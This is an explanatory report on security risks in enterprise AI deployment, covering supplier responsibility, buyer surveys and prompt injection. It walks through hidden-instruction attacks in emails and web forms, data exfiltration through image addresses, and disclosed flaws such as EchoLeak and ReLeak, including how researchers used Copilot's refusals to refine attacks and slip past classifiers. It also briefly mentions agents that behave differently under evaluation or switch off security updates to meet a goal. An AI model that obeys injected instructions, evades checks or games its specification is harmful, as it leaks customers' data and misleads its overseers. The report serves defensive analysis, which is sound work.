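# Security and robustness as a customer concern in enterprise AI deployment

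## Who buys AI, who supplies it and what can fail

Enterprise AI deployment is the use of artificial intelligence by companies and public bodies, for instance to answer customers, search internal documents or process forms. Much of it now runs on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a given text, which lets them answer questions, summarize documents and write letters. A company that gives part of its work to such a system takes on new risks as well as ones familiar from other software. Outsiders may attack the system, and it may leak data, take unauthorized steps, give wrong answers or stop working. The buyer usually did not build the system and cannot inspect most of it, so to judge it the buyer relies heavily on assurance from suppliers, meaning evidence that a system or supplier meets a stated requirement.

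The running example is an invented insurer whose customers report claims by email. It has bought an assistant that reads each message in the claims inbox, looks up the sender in the customer records and drafts a reply, which a claims handler checks and sends. The assistant comes from a software company that specializes in insurance, and that company pays a large AI laboratory for the use of its language model.

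### Who controls what

The laboratory in this example is the model provider, which trains a model and serves it to others, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. The software company is the application vendor, which builds a product around the model. Real supply chains are often longer. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes eight roles in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), including the company that hosts the model, the company that supplies the software agents run on and the company that supplies data. One firm can hold several roles. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are also application vendors because they sell finished products, ChatGPT and Claude.

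How much the buyer controls depends on what it buys. It can take a finished application, build its own application on a managed platform that offers a catalog of models, or run a model itself on machines it owns or rents. Condensed from CoSAI's tables, the division looks like this:

| | Finished application | Managed platform | Model the buyer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Provider trains it; buyer evaluates and selects it | Buyer selects and deploys it, and answers for its safety |
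| Standing instructions | Application vendor | Buyer | Buyer |
| Connected data | Buyer classifies it; vendor answers for what the system retrieves | Shared | Buyer |
| Permissions | Vendor builds the controls; buyer sets the rules | Buyer, with the platform's identity tools | Buyer |
| Monitoring | Vendor supplies usage data; buyer watches use | Platform supplies usage data; buyer watches its application | Buyer |

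The insurer is in the first column. It cannot retrain the model, and it probably cannot rewrite the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt). But it decides which customer records the assistant may open, and its claims handlers are the most likely to notice a strange draft.

CoSAI's stated principle is that every component has exactly one accountable party, but its tables list retrieved documents on a managed platform as "shared". The claims email is harder to assign. CoSAI makes the customer answerable for what users type and, in a finished application, makes the vendor answerable for the documents the system retrieves. But a stranger wrote the email, and nobody at the vendor selected it. Either company could arguably be accountable, and they should agree which one is before something goes wrong, because CoSAI leaves liability to law and contract.

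Suppliers also helped write the framework. CoSAI lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors in *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026). The division of responsibility does not seem especially favorable to suppliers, though, because a model provider must answer for its model's own susceptibility to manipulation and document the weaknesses it knows of.

In its guidance on shared responsibility for AI, Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products, because these leave the buyer the least to design, operate and secure. Microsoft sells such products and so benefits from this advice, but the advice does follow from the table. The drawback, as CoSAI explains, is that the buyer sees little of how the model behaves and depends on the provider's safety systems.

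A buyer can also become a developer without meaning to. The European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), uses three roles, which AI News lists as developers, system operators and data custodians. In the outlet's example, a financial firm that adapts an open-source model to detect fraud is both a developer and a system operator. The insurer would also take on a developer's duties if it trained a freely available model further on its old claims files.

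### Security, robustness and reliability

Security means protecting a system's data, actions and availability from people who try to subvert it. Robustness is the ability to keep behaving as intended when inputs are unusual, changed or hostile. Reliability is consistently correct behavior over time in ordinary use, which is close to the wording in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards body NIST, adopts a definition that limits reliability to "a given time interval, under given conditions". A vendor's claim of reliability therefore means little if it omits the interval and the conditions.

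An assistant can be reliable without being secure. Suppose the insurer's assistant has drafted correct replies to ordinary claims for six months. Then someone sends a claim with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to put another customer's address in the reply, and the address appears in the draft. The six-month record was accurate, but it included no attacks, so it was evidence only of reliability.

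An assistant can be secure but unreliable. Suppose the vendor has secured the assistant so that no outsider can steer it and it can open only the sender's own record, but it still regularly misreads the policy and quotes the wrong deductible. NIST mentions this combination in passing, listing systems that are "inaccurate but secure" among the undesirable ones.

Robustness can also fail without an attacker. The assistant handles the usual emails well. After a storm, customers write in half-sentences from their phones and attach photographs of handwritten lists. In the same week, the insurer's database team renames a field in the customer records. The assistant's drafts get worse, although every customer is honest and the model has not changed.

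Not all writers define these terms the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as the broad term and divides it into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its actual success) and safety (a limit on how bad the failures are). The scheme comes from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, and the paper's tests exclude deliberate attacks. A high reliability score would therefore help the insurer judge how the system would handle the storm, but not the white text. The paper also stresses that all four parts are independent of raw capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable while a weaker one is dependable within a narrow range of tasks.

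### One stream of text

The white text in the claims email can work because a language model receives its whole input as a single run of text. In a simple version of the insurer's assistant, each email sets off roughly these steps:

1. The vendor's software takes the system prompt, which might tell the model to draft a polite reply, use only the sender's own record and never promise payment.
2. The software adds the text of the email.
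3. It fetches the sender's record from the insurer's database and adds that as well.
4. It cuts the joined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the full sequence to the model.
5. The model computes which token is likely to come next. The software appends one and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

The model processes the vendor's text and the customer's text in the same way. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that system prompts and user inputs are both strings of ordinary language, so the model cannot tell instructions from input by data type and has to rely on its training and the wording of the prompts.

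Older software often does have such a boundary. When a website passes a customer's name to a database, the programmer can use a parameterized query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the name. The database engine cannot interpret anything the customer types into the slot as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model there is neither "data" nor "instruction", only the next token. Developers can mark the email as untrusted, and model providers can train models to give priority to the system prompt. Both measures lower the risk, but neither gives the model a built-in boundary between data and instructions. The model may therefore follow an order inside an email, and security specialists call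 the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection.

### From chatbot to agent

An agent takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or changing records, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the difference as a loop: the agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks what happened and revises the plan, and it keeps going until it has finished or has to ask a person. In the company's example, an agent handles photographed receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each one, extracts the amount, chooses a category and submits the expense. The expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap. Because the agent does not know the cap, it asks the user whether it may look up the expense policy on the shared drive, and then tries again.

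Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model itself decides how to proceed. The simple assistant in the five steps doesn't meet that definition, because the vendor's software fetches the record by a fixed rule. In the product the insurer actually bought, the model itself chooses what to search for, can search again if the first record looks wrong, and saves the draft to the mailbox. Each search result is added to the same stream of text and affects what the model does next.

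An agent in Anthropic's account has four components:

- the model;
- the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates;
- the tools, which for the insurer are the record search and the mailbox;
- the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach.

In the insurer's case these have different owners. The laboratory trained the model, the vendor wrote the harness, and the insurer opened its database and inbox to the assistant. Anthropic argues that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the work of training a model well. A model provider has an interest in saying so, since it spreads the responsibility, but government agencies with no product to sell agree. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with cyber agencies from the United States,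 Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that every component of an agent adds places where an attacker can get in.

Agents also differ in how much they do before a person reviews their work. CoSAI grades this from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where people review its decisions afterwards. Its example of level 2, where a person approves before anything takes effect, is document drafting. The insurer's assistant is at level 2 as long as a claims handler reads each draft. If the insurer let it send routine replies on its own and had people handle only the exceptions, it would be at about level 4. Under CoSAI's scheme, the supplier of the agent software would then share accountability for the assistant's behavior with the application vendor. The insurer would still have to set the limits and decide what permissions an unsupervised assistant should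 have.

### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

When companies buy ordinary software, the supplier usually states what the program must do, testers check that it does so, an auditor may issue a certificate, and everyone relies on the result until the next version. Much of this routine also works for AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that AI systems are still IT systems and that companies should handle their security within existing frameworks. A buyer can check the vendor's login controls, encryption and backups much as it would for an accounting package, but the routine doesn't work for the model's behavior.

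One reason is that the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions. The agencies attribute this to chance in the model's output and to changes in the surrounding text or the state of other systems. Passing a test once therefore doesn't show that the assistant will pass it consistently. Rabanser and colleagues run every task several times and score how consistent the outcomes are. If a task succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when exactly half succeed.

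Suppose two assistants each get four claims in five right. The first always fails on the same fifth, such as claims involving two vehicles, and scores 1. The second has a one-in-five chance of failing on any claim, and with enough runs it scores about 0.36. A single pass through the test set would not distinguish them. The insurer could send two-vehicle claims to a person and trust the first assistant with the rest, but it would have to check every draft from the second.

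No one can write a full specification for the assistant either, because its input is whatever people put in emails. Its designers also did not program its responses one by one. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) repeats a remark by Chris Olah, one of the company's founders, that people grow such systems more than they build them, and adds that the capabilities that emerge are not always predictable. Short specifications leave gaps that an agent may fill badly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which might meet its specification by switching off security updates because they require a restart. They add that some agents behave differently during an evaluation, which makes even a thorough test before purchase less reliable.

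The product also changes after the buyer has signed. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams that run agents in daily operation and report that prompts and tests tend to become tied to the behavior of one particular model. A newer model, even a more capable one, can then break a working agent, so some teams keep an old model running beside the new one. The interviews don't establish how common the problem is, but the insurer's case illustrates how it can arise. The vendor tuned its instructions to one model, and the laboratory decides when to replace that model. The vendor may also revise the system prompt, and the insurer's own staff may connect another database. A year after purchase, the insurer may no longer be running the combination of model, instructions, data and permissions described in the original test report.

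## What companies say they worry about

The evidence on what buyers fear comes mainly from surveys, and security vendors paid for many of them. Respondents name fairly similar risks across the surveys, but the share who report an AI security incident in the past year ranges from 15% to 92%.

### The risks buyers name

For Okta's *Survey* (2026), the research firm AlphaSights questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026 about the security of AI agents. Data leakage worried 83% of them, and 80% worried about over-privileged access, meaning that an agent can reach more than its task requires. These two also came highest when respondents ranked the concerns. Respondents also named unauthorized actions, connections that bypass oversight, stray login credentials, prompt injection, intruders moving from one system to the next, and missing audit records.

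The top two concerns are three percentage points apart, or four or five people in a sample of 150, so their order means little. Okta also has a stake in the answers, because it sells software for managing logins and permissions and is promoting a protocol for controlling what agents can reach. About 95% of respondents said that such a protocol would raise their confidence, but saying so didn't commit them to anything. Similarly, 98% will take agent controls into account when they renew software contracts, yet only 17% called those controls a significant requirement. Every concern that Okta lists is about security, so respondents who worried mostly about wrong answers from AI had no obvious way to record it.

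O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and courses with less to gain from any particular answer, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 49% put data leaking through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and the same share worried about staff trusting unchecked output. On agents, the top worry was excessive permissions or the lack of a clear owner, followed by poor monitoring.

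Only 11% worried about prompt injection. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly considers that low, and points to research in which about one résumé in a hundred contained hidden instructions for AI screening tools. The figure may be low partly because the categories overlap. In the insurer's case, the white text in the claims email is a prompt injection, the other customer's address in the draft is a data leak, and the assistant could fetch that address only because it had access to too many records. A security officer who fears this kind of email could choose any of the three categories, and would perhaps choose data leaks because that is the resulting harm.

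The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers outside the security department, at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026), *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that 87% say their organization needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Most managers would probably say their controls could be better, so the narrower answers are more useful. About 45% believe their people use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable, 37% say AI has confused who owns a decision, and 31% report unapproved tools in use. Pogorelec quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy with an interest in AI projects, but these survey questions do not favor any one product.

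In a survey for the software company OpenText, the Ponemon Institute asked 1,878 IT and security practitioners why their organization would not adopt agents. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that the most common reason was a lack of proper risk and security controls, cited by 43%. Complex integration was close behind at 38%, followed by poor data at 33% and unclear business value at 28%.

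### How many have had an incident

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents, polled security leaders in several countries. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports the British results, and *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) reports the German ones. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells agent controls, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which also sells agent controls, and TechInformed breaks down the answers. The lowest figures come from the *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* by Cybersecurity Insiders (2026), which the security vendor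 Netskope distributes, and the *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* by Lakera (2025), a company that sells protection for AI systems.

| Survey | Event counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow in Germany, from IT Finanzmagazin | Security incident linked to agents, past year | 92% |
| ServiceNow in the UK, from Kelly | Security incident linked to agents, past year | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | At least one agent-related incident, past year | 65% |
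| EMA, from TechInformed | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorized access | 65% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | An AI near miss | 39% |
| Lakera | Security incident involving generative AI, past year | 15% |

The two 65% figures count different things. EMA's combines the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on the organization with the 36% who caught the agent before it did material harm. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, every respondent who reported an incident also reported material business impact. The respondents must have understood the questions differently, or the Alliance's questionnaire made it hard to answer "no effect". Counting only incidents that did harm, EMA's figure is 29%, less than half of the Alliance's. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, nearly half of organizations reported an agent-related security incident.

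EMA also surveyed only organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents, and 91% of respondents worked in technology functions. Its 65% figure therefore can't be generalized to all companies. Even if the 202 respondents were a random sample of such organizations, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 6.5 percentage points.

ServiceNow's figures are higher still, and the number of agents may explain much of the difference. According to IT Finanzmagazin, 54% of the German companies run between 100 and 999 agents, and another 29% run more than 1,000. Suppose a company has *n* agents and each independently has a chance *q* of causing an incident within a year. The chance of at least one incident is then 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 2.1%, that chance is 10% with five agents and 88% with 100. Real agents share models and permissions, so their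 failures are not independent and these numbers are only illustrative. Still, the 88% could be accurate and be of little use to the insurer, which has one assistant, in estimating its own risk.

A loose definition pushes the figure up further. An "agent-related security incident" could be a stolen database or an agent that tried to open the wrong folder and failed. Some of the incidents were probably serious, since only 36% of British respondents told ServiceNow they could contain one within 24 hours. But a buyer can't tell from the incident figure alone how many were serious.

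Survey figures on AI security concerns depend partly on wording. In Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026), 59% of more than 650 senior security leaders "confirmed or suspected" shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without the employer's approval or knowledge. The figure doesn't separate confirmed cases from suspected ones. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention, reports that 97% of enterprise leaders expect a material security or fraud incident involving AI agents within 12 months, but "material" includes any customer impact or regulatory exposure. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92% of respondents said they were concerned about the security implications of agents. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026 Survey Methodology* (2026) lists 1,540 respondents in 14 countries,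 all security leaders and practitioners. Such people are likely to say they are concerned about security, and a large sample does little to correct for that. In the same survey, 96% said that defensive AI, which Darktrace sells, significantly improves their capabilities.

Publicity can then overstate survey results. The Cloud Security Alliance announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but 82% of respondents had reported discovering previously unknown agents at some point in the past year, so those agents were no longer unknown. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* states that 31% of agent pilots have been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, EMA had asked what happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production, so the 31% is a share of respondents, who were describing only pilots that had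 already stalled.

The sponsors' commercial interests probably don't explain the whole gap between the figures, since Lakera also sells a security product and published the lowest figure in the table. Its survey dates from 2025, when agents were probably rarer, so some of the gap may reflect a real increase.

Companies may also miss incidents. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily and completely produce a record of what an agent had done over the previous 30 days. For those companies, "no known out-of-scope action" is weak evidence that nothing happened. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that seven of the 202 organizations usually first heard of such behavior from a customer or partner.

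Leaks by employees are even harder for a security department to see. Neon Cyber, a security vendor, surveyed office workers as well as security and IT leaders, and the workers admitted to putting more company data into AI tools than the leaders assumed. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne, "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app", and said they understood the security implications. The true rate of incidents could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures, and which it is can't be determined from these surveys.

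### Executives and their staff

The answers also depend on the respondent's rank. According to Security Management, 65% of executives told Ponemon that their organization had tools or processes for responding to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injections, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. TechRound (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 IT professionals by the security company Heimdal, in which 29% of senior executives in the United States considered AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage it. The gap was smaller in Britain, at 18% to 11%. SANS (2026), a security training organization, found that half of leaders believed their organization had a formal AI program, but practitioners disagreed.

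When executives and technicians disagree about whether their company has a process for responding to attacks, the technicians' answer is probably the better guide. Executives may know of a companywide process that a technician has never had to use, but a process that technicians have not heard of will not help much during an attack. An insurer's board, for example, could learn more by asking a claims handler what to do with a suspicious draft than by asking the head of IT whether a procedure exists.

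The same respondent can give conflicting answers. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access required for their task. Another 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Answers about a company's practices are more reliable than answers about respondents' confidence. Admissions of poor practice are especially believable because respondents have little reason to make their own department look worse than it is.

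### Suppliers that buyers cannot check

Interviews can reveal worries that are missing from the lists survey respondents usually choose from. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports on one-hour structured interviews with fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers already used AI in core business processes. Ten described having to put blind faith in third parties' compliance. One could test the company's own security measures but had no comparable way to test a provider's. Even after visiting the data center, this participant would have to take its security on trust, and so could not assure the company's clients that their AI systems were secure.

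Some participants were skeptical of certificates, the usual substitute for inspection. They described bonuses that depend on obtaining a certificate, and auditors who discuss their findings with the company before writing the official report. One participant objected that ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, does not suit AI because it records a system's state at one point in time.

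Three of the fifteen interviewees found existing security measures sufficient for at least part of their AI, though two of those three worked in nontechnical roles. The researchers recruited the fifteen through their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common any of these views is. They do show how doubt spreads along a supply chain, because a company that cannot verify its supplier cannot give its own customers firm assurances.

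JPMorgan Chase's security chief made a similar complaint in April 2025, although the bank has far more bargaining power than most of these companies. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Opet (2025) wrote that several of the bank's suppliers had suffered incidents over the previous three years and that the bank had to cut some of them off. The letter is about online software in general, but its main example is an AI tool that organizes calendars. The tool connects directly to the company's email with a "read-only" role and a stored access token. Attackers who take over the tool can read everything it can, including confidential messages. The insurer's assistant, which reads the claims inbox, presents the same risk.

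Opet asked suppliers for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" rather than annual compliance checks. He also warned about suppliers' own suppliers, which for the insurer would include the laboratory behind the vendor's product. JPMorgan, as a buyer, benefits if suppliers pay for more of the security, and the letter includes no count of the incidents. But the bank was not selling a remedy, and cutting off a supplier is costly, which makes the complaint more credible than a ticked box. Opet ended by urging customers to reject such connections until something better is available, which a large bank can do more easily than a midsized insurer with one suitable vendor.

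### How the concerns rank

Taken together, the evidence supports roughly this order among buyers:

1. **Data leakage.** It came first in Okta's survey and joint first in O'Reilly's.
2. **Wrong output that nobody checks.** It tied for first in O'Reilly's survey, and 45% of Vanson Bourne's business respondents believe it happens in their company. All fifteen of McCormack's interviewees raised problems with the accuracy and reliability of data, though the interviews were partly about data.
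3. **Agents with too much access.** This was a close second in Okta's survey and the leading worry about agents in O'Reilly's.
4. **Losing track of AI tools and agents**, including shadow AI.
5. **Prompt injection**, named by few, although it can cause the first and exploit the third.

The first three clearly belong near the top, but their order changes with the list of options and with who is answering. The lower rankings are even less certain. Unverifiable suppliers and loss of service cannot be ranked because the main surveys of concerns did not report them as separate options.

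Developers seem to rank the risks differently from security staff. Pan and colleagues found that teams running agents ranked reliability first. Developers see wrong answers every week but may never see a breach. Security officers are responsible for breaches and seldom hear about errors such as a misquoted deductible. If the insurer let only its security department write the requirements for the assistant, it would probably get detailed rules on access and too few on whether the drafts are correct.

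## How hidden instructions take over an AI assistant

Prompt injection, the technique behind the white text in the insurer's claims email, has a direct and an indirect form. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions into the assistant. This is less of a risk to the insurer, because only its claims handlers can use the assistant. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant and instead puts instructions in something it will read later. The insurer is more exposed to this form because anyone can write to the claims inbox.

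### From a claims email to a leak

An indirect attack on the insurer would go roughly like this:

1. A stranger sends a claim about a dented bumper. Below the visible text is a passage in white on white, addressed to the assistant.
2. When the assistant starts on the reply, the vendor's software gives the model the system prompt, any request from the claims handler and the whole email, white text included.
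3. The model treats the white text as part of its task and searches the customer records for somebody else's file.
4. The contents of that file join the same stream of text.
5. The model writes details from the file into something that leaves the company.

The draft reply can leak the extra details if the handler sends it without noticing them, but an image can leak them sooner. Many programs load web images automatically by sending the image's address to the server that holds it. If the model has put a policy number into that address, the server's owner receives the number as soon as the draft appears on the handler's screen, before the handler has approved anything. Zenity, which sells security for agents, traces this method to researcher Johann Rehberger's demonstration against a Bing assistant in June 2023. The method still worked in a Microsoft product in 2026.

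Hidden instructions can make an AI system leak data if it has access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out. The software developer Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The theft needs all three, so removing any one of them stops it.

The insurer can't avoid outside text, because its customers report claims by email. (A company whose assistant reads only documents written by its own staff can come much closer to avoiding it.) The insurer can do more to protect private data. If the assistant can open only the sender's own record, instructions in the white text can expose little that the sender doesn't already know, provided the insurer has verified the sender's identity. The insurer can also block the obvious ways for data to leave by allowing only plain text in drafts, without images or live links, and by sending replies only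 to the address on file.

These measures stop theft, but hidden instructions can do other damage. White text can make the assistant describe a doubtful claim as already approved, even if it can't access private data or send data out. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests estimating the upper limit of the damage as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, which for the insurer are the record search and the mailbox. The estimate takes an afternoon and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

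### Why there may never be a complete fix

David C considers it "very possible" that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection as they can SQL injection, a similar-looking attack on databases. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by separating data from instructions, but a language model has no boundary between the two. He warns that security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect a similar fix for prompt injection.

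David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. An insurer's assistant, for example, can open customer records that a stranger can't, but the stranger's text can steer the assistant. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose authority it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they can't reliably make that check. Developers can therefore only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the harm it does, and a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

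His argument is about how current models work, and he states it as a probability. It might not apply to a model that processed trusted and untrusted text through separate channels. But even if someone builds such a model, the history of SQL injection is discouraging. Researchers described that attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Although SQL injection has a full remedy, a decade of breaches passed before better defaults made it rare. Hidden instructions have no full remedy, and companies are already connecting language models to their mail and records.

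### Flaws in products on sale

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how the pattern appears in products that large companies use. In each case, security researchers found the flaw and reported it to the vendor before publishing.

| Flaw | Product | Found by | Victim has to click | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | No | January 2025 | May 2025 |
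| CoSnitch | Microsoft Copilot Personal | Varonis | Yes, once | December 2025 | August 2026 |
| SalesBleed | Salesforce Agentforce | Zenity Labs | No | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs | No | July and August 2026 | September to November 2026 |

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail, files and chats. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the head of Aim Labs describes an attack that began with an email from outside the company, which the recipient did not have to open. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something ordinary, Copilot could retrieve the email along with genuine documents and follow the instructions in it. Anything in the model's working text, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had just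 fetched, could then leak through an image address. Reddy and Gujral stress in their case study, *EchoLeak*, that the attacker could be remote and needed no account with the victim's company.

As far as Ravia knew, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Customers depended on Microsoft for a fix, which it finished about four months after the report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

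A year later, on December 3, 2026, the same team announced three more zero-click attacks on the product in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Like EchoLeak, all three started with an unread email, and they differed only in how the data got out. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three routes. The first, as in EchoLeak, was an image address, with Microsoft's own Bing service passing the data to an outside server. The second was a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot had created, which Microsoft's background systems followed when they processed the file. The third was Copilot's code interpreter, a closed-off area where it runs small programs, from which the researchers sent data straight to an outside server.

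The file route is the most awkward for a buyer because an employee watching the screen would have seen nothing wrong. According to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. The interpreter flaw contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which guaranteed that the interpreter's environment had no network traffic in or out. A buyer who had asked about the risk would therefore have received a clear but false written answer.

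Microsoft fixed the interpreter within four to seven weeks of the report and the Bing route within about twelve to sixteen weeks. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Faisal notes that two of the three entries in the public catalog of software flaws were still empty placeholders at publication, so a security department that learns of flaws from that catalog would have found no details of those two.

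SalesBleed shows the same weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's system of agents that work on customer records. Many Salesforce customers put a contact form on their website, and what a visitor types there goes directly into the records. An attacker could hide instructions in such a form and wait for an agent to process the entry. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the researchers' version of the attack collected company names and deal sizes, but could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach.

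This was the second such attack through the same form. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported a flaw called ForcedLeak, which let attackers plant instructions through the contact form and send data out through an image request. Ravia described it in The Hacker News (2025) as a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Salesforce responded that September by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses. SalesBleed got around this control, and Salesforce fixed it in August 2026. By Poireault's account, both repairs addressed how data got out, and attackers could still plant instructions through the form.

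Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw further from the insurer's situation because it is in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. It concerns employers mainly when staff use a private assistant for work. The victim had to click a link that started Copilot with the attacker's prompt. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the attacker could take whatever the victim had told Copilot, as well as mail, stored files and calendar entries from any other accounts the victim had connected.

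One part of CoSnitch was an unusually persistent indirect injection. If Copilot summarized a web page prepared by an attacker, instructions from the page could enter its permanent memory of the user. Changing the password, closing all sessions and re-enrolling the device did not remove them. IT departments usually take these steps after a break-in, so they could have declared an account clean while the instructions were still there.

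The researchers found CoSnitch by asking Copilot why it refused certain requests and using its explanations to plan the next attempt. The ReLeak team automated a similar process. Antipov reports that the team directed AI agents to write test cases, analyze Copilot's refusals and adjust the next round. Criminals can presumably do this too, so finding new flaws takes less work.

### Demonstrations and crimes

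Criminals are not known to have exploited any of these flaws. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. TechRadar reports that Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak when it published. Poireault mentions no theft through SalesBleed, but does not say whether Salesforce looked for any.

Microsoft's statement is the strongest of these, because Microsoft runs the servers the EchoLeak data would have passed through and could search its own records. Cato and Varonis can report only what they happened to see. Victims would also have had trouble noticing an attack, since Ravia's team could make Copilot leave the malicious email out of the sources it cited. The lack of known victims is still somewhat reassuring, because stolen data often surfaces when criminals try to sell it or demand a ransom.

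Cato, Varonis and Zenity, which found the flaws, also sell products against such attacks and gain from alarming headlines. Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak is a vendor's opinion. The flaws themselves are harder to dismiss, because Microsoft and Salesforce fixed them despite having good reason to dispute them.

People do use hidden instructions outside the laboratory, though. Job applicants concealed text in the résumés that Mike Loukides of O'Reilly mentioned because they wanted an interview. Insurance claimants have a similar motive, and a customer who adds a line to make a claim look stronger may be a more likely attacker for the insurer than a thief seeking other people's addresses. Blocking the ways data can leave the system does not stop that customer.

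### Training the model and scanning its input

Training a model to rank the system prompt above outside text makes it less likely to obey instructions hidden in that text, as does marking the text as data, but neither method rules this out. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking text this way made injection harder. Vendors try to measure how likely a model is to obey hidden instructions by running test attacks.

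Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* suggests where such training fails: Copilot did not carry out blunt orders, but could be misled by instructions that resembled legitimate requests. Claims emails are full of legitimate requests. An elderly customer might reasonably write, "Please send the confirmation to my daughter, who is dealing with this for me," and a thief might write the same thing. A claims handler can phone the customer to check, but the model has only the text. If the vendor trains the assistant to ignore every request in an email, it will disregard what honest customers want, but if it is trained to be helpful, some thieves will benefit.

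A classifier is a separate program that scans incoming text for signs of an attack before the model sees it. Microsoft's classifier failed to stop EchoLeak in 2025 and failed again in all three ReLeak attacks. The EchoLeak email got past the classifier because it read like instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks to train a classifier on. Filters that look for known phrases do even worse because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

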